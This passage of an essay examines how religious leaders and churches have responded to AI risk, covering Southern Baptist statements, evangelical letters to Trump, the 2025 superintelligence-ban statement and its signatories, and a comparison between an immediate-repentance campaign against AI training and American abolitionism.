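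Of the acts that religious critics of AI condemn, treating a machine as a person is the furthest from catastrophe and the one churches can do most about. A pastor who lets a chatbot counsel a grieving family, for example, can stop immediately. In June 2026, Southern Baptist leaders issued the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) through Lifeway, the denomination's publisher. They wrote that AI tools "are not moral subjects" and that Christians must not blur the line between humans and machines in any way.

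Churchgoers who use a chatbot have a much weaker connection with training and racing. Catholic moral theology distinguishes between someone who shares a wrongdoer's aim and someone who only contributes to the wrong. A subscriber who wants help with a spreadsheet only contributes, and very slightly. Church statements may discuss how to use AI at such length partly because most members of a congregation can repent of misusing it, while hardly any have trained it.

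### What religious leaders have signed

Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* reports that the Southern Baptists' 2023 resolution was believed to be the first statement on AI ethics from a major denomination. It called for "the utmost care and discernment", a demand so general that it would be hard to show anyone had disobeyed it. Such resolutions do not bind Southern Baptists, as The Christian Post (2023) explained.

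In May 2025 two evangelical ministers with ties to Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, organised an open letter to him. They supported powerful AI tools but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. Fox News reported that the 18 signatories asked for an advisory council, or an existing agency, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. This is a small request compared with the danger, since a president could appoint the council and ignore it.

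Other faith leaders asked only that Congress let states keep regulating AI. In June 2025 the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group on technology policy, wrote to the four party leaders in Congress opposing a proposed moratorium on state regulation. The following week the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, though many other groups had also opposed it. When the proposal returned that autumn, faith leaders sent a similar letter, hosted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), asking Congress to keep it out of the annual defence bill. Both letters defended a power states already had, as the campaign for the Endangered Species Act had defended an existing law.

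On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would not be lifted until scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed safely and keep control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. The institute, which organised the statement, is a think tank concerned with large-scale risks. More than 800 prominent people signed at the start, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and the total later passed 71,000.

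The religious signatories included Moore, Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes several signatories, who do not seem to agree on what they signed. Moore called creating superintelligent machines unnecessary, as well as "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Kim warned against racing to build superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters", which suggests that he might accept it with the right parameters. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Neither Moore nor Kim cited scripture in these comments.

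In the same week, Jewish and Christian leaders at a summit in Rome signed the Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence, whose five principles the National Association of Evangelicals still promotes. (Deseret News (2025) dates the signing to 22 October, while other accounts give the 23rd.) Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* lists Moore, Kim, Torjesen, Rabbi David Bashevkin and Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute among the signatories. They agreed on a "collective moral red line", under which nobody should develop superintelligence "until we agree it is safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". They also refused to worship AI, so the statement condemns two different acts, one by companies and one by believers.

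Statements that cover more faiths tend to cover more subjects. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity Discussion Draft* (August 2026) described the concerns of Muslims, Hindus, Sikhs, Buddhists and others, and discussed benchmarks, legislation, school curricula and lawsuits. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part in talks between faith leaders and technology companies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "religious communities see priorities differently". A statement that satisfies all these communities is unlikely to focus on one act.

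The main demands compare as follows:

| Demand | Addressed to | Deadline | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advisory council on AI | President Trump | None | Yes |
| No federal block on state AI laws | Four leaders of Congress | The vote on each bill | Yes |
| A prohibition on superintelligence | Nobody in particular | None | Not without a test for superintelligence |
| The red line in the Rome statement | Humanity | None | No, because "we" could mean anyone |
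| Enforceable limits on autonomous weapons | Two committees of Congress | None, though the signatories want swift action | Largely, once Congress writes the limits into law |
| Careful use of AI in ministry | Southern Baptist ministers | None | Partly, within a congregation |

The demands that are easiest to check do little to prevent catastrophe. The prohibition on superintelligence addresses catastrophe directly, but it is much vaguer than the debt campaigners' four-part request. Nobody can be certain, when a system is half-trained, that it will outperform every human. A campaign would need a limit on something measurable in advance, such as the computing power a company uses, along with a government to enforce the limit and a start date.

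In Britain, 70 members of both houses of Parliament have at least named who should act, by asking the prime minister to adopt an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and to lead efforts towards an international ban.

### British evangelicals disagree about the danger

In September 2026 Evangelicals Now asked Christian scientists and ministers in Britain about warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Gavin Merrifield, who leads Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about companies that became cautious just as their investments looked shaky. John Wyatt, who has compared AI with Isaiah's idols, thought extinction "overblown" but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, and Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister, both cited Babel.

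David Watts, a biophysicist, was the most dismissive. He called belief in the inevitability of superintelligence a myth based on a materialist worldview, and argued that machines could replace humanity only through robots, which need electricity. If superintelligent robots did exist, he expected rival factions of them to threaten each other with mutual destruction. Such a standoff would still endanger the people living among them. His argument about robots also overlooks engineered diseases, which Amodei discusses. But campaigners could use Watts's first point, because a ban makes sense only if superintelligence is not inevitable.

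Merrifield's suspicion is reasonable, but it concerns the companies' motives rather than the size of the danger. He also noted that people outside the companies had been calling for caution for years. Everyone the newspaper interviewed agreed that simply rejecting AI was not the answer. They disagreed mostly about the evidence, and those who cited Babel did not use it to settle how likely a catastrophe is.

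### Religious arguments for building AI

Many of the critics also want people to build AI. Moore and Rodriguez told Trump that they wanted "to see the AI revolution accelerating responsibly", according to WORD FM's *Trump Drafting Executive Order that Could Block State AI Laws*. The leaders in Rome affirmed that human beings can "co-create with the Divine". Torjesen thinks AI could help people overcome serious environmental and health problems, and connects this with the commands to love one's neighbour and care for creation. The Southern Baptist leaders call technology a gift and accept that God can use AI to spread the gospel. They add that God controls the development of AI and that nothing anyone creates will surprise him. This belief could reassure a frightened pastor, but it could also make a warning seem less urgent.

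The critics reconcile these views by supporting AI tools and opposing superintelligence. The distinction is sensible, but none of their statements defines the boundary it depends on. A system that designs medicines may need many of the abilities that would make it dangerous.

The strongest case for building superintelligence rests on the duty to heal. If superintelligence would cure diseases that ordinary tools cannot, people would die waiting for cures under a long ban, and they would be easier to picture than the victims of a catastrophe. Moore answers that superintelligence is unnecessary because tools will be enough. He may be right, but theology cannot confirm a prediction about technology. Pope Leo's position is easier to defend because it is more modest. He wrote that a slower pace "does not mean opposing progress" (quoted in NTD's *Pope Says Slower Pace of Developing AI Might Be Needed*).

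### Whether a ban is cheap or costly

Most Americans would probably see little sacrifice in a ban on superintelligence, since they would be giving up something they don't have. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development. The institute has an interest in the result, and respondents did not have to say what they would sacrifice, but the margin is large.

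Most countries have no company close to building superintelligence, so they would lose little by agreeing to a ban, but their agreement would also achieve little. For the United States and China, a ban would be at best what Busby calls a costly moral action, so the outcome would depend on gatekeepers.

Senior American officials were unsympathetic when the statement appeared. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* notes that the director of the White House science office had recently dismissed existential risk, and that Trump's AI adviser had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". On 22 September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in". He also wanted to rename it "superintelligence". If the name spreads, a petition to prohibit superintelligence will sound like a petition to abolish chatbots,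 and the ban will seem to require people to give up far more than its supporters intend.

Campaigners therefore need people whom the gatekeepers trust, as Jesse Helms trusted the Christian conservatives who spoke to him about debt. Moore, an early supporter of Trump, is an obvious candidate, although in 2025 he used his access to ask for a council. Each country also loses less from a ban if its rivals accept it. A company that stops together with its competitors may lose much less than one that stops alone and loses its lead. This is presumably why executives who keep building can also ask for a slowdown. Campaigners in smaller countries could therefore do most by asking their governments to start negotiations.

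### Slavery as a sin to repent of immediately

AI development can seem to involve so many people that no one in particular is to blame. American abolitionists faced the same difficulty with slavery, which rested on law, custom and a large part of the economy. They responded by treating slavery as a sin that particular people were committing every day.

In *Confessional Protest* (2002), the sociologist Michael Young argues that the first national social movements in the United States grew out of this kind of preaching. Evangelical revivals had taught people to confess their sins in public and change their lives. Activists combined this practice with the idea that the nation had special sins, above all drinking and slavery, and called on both individuals and the country to repent. Temperance supporters all signed the same pledge to give up alcohol, so each of them had something specific to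 do.

The founders of the American Anti-Slavery Society applied this reasoning to slavery in 1833. In their *Declaration of Sentiments*, they wrote that the nation was "bound to repent instantly". They cited Exodus 21:16, which makes kidnapping a capital crime, and called every American who held a slave "a man-stealer". They rejected compensation for slaveholders and schemes to send freed people abroad. They also asked Congress to suppress the slave trade between states and to abolish slavery in the territories it governed. They held that people who owned no slaves had duties too, and promised to rid the churches of any part in slavery and to prefer goods made by free workers.

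Within five years, the society had about 1,350 local chapters and almost 250,000 members, according to Masters and Young (2022) in *The Power of Religious Activism in Tocqueville's America*. They compared 55 counties in New York State and found that, after allowing for economic and political differences, antislavery societies appeared and grew more readily where evangelists had been active. This is better evidence than one famous sermon, but counties with more revivals may have differed in other ways, and the study did not measure what the preachers said about slavery.

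Moderate Protestants thought that the abolitionists blamed individuals too harshly. Oshatz's *No Ordinary Sin* (2010) describes how the minister Edward Beecher proposed the idea of "organic sin", which let him condemn slavery without calling every slaveholder a sinner. William Smith, a proslavery professor, rejected this distinction. He agreed with the abolitionists that if slavery was wrong, every slaveholder was guilty, and he wanted no excuse based on necessity. The theologian Charles Hodge pointed out in 1849 that "the good people of Boston" encouraged slavery far more by buying its products than missionaries did by hiring a few slaves. The same objection could apply to a preacher who uses a chatbot to help write a sermon condemning AI companies.

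Critics who took an abolitionist approach to AI would tell engineers and executives that training a system they cannot control is wrong now, whatever their competitors do. They would probably reject the employees' appeal to pace AI development, much as the society's founders rejected gradual emancipation.

The comparison with slavery is inexact, partly because the victims of an AI catastrophe do not exist yet, whereas anyone could see enslaved people, who could describe what they had suffered. Slaveholders also intended to keep people in bondage, while AI developers hope their systems will do no harm. Exodus 21:16 describes something close to what slave traders did, although the same chapter also regulates slavery, and slaveholders quoted the Bible too. The law of the goring ox fits the training of an AI system less closely, because the owner had seen what the ox could do.

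Immediatism was also much better at recruiting supporters than at converting slaveholders. The society founded chapters only in northern states. Southerners used legal repression and violence against its organisers, and slavery ended through a civil war. A similar campaign might lead many churchgoers to condemn AI training without persuading any of the few hundred people who direct it.

The most serious difference between slavery and AI risk is what one person's repentance achieves. A slaveholder who freed a woman ended that wrong for her, even if his neighbours freed nobody. A laboratory that stops training dangerous systems protects no one in particular if its rivals carry on, and its executives can argue that a more careless company will take its place. A preacher can answer that other people's sins don't excuse one's own, which is sound theology, but the danger would remain until the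 other laboratories stopped.
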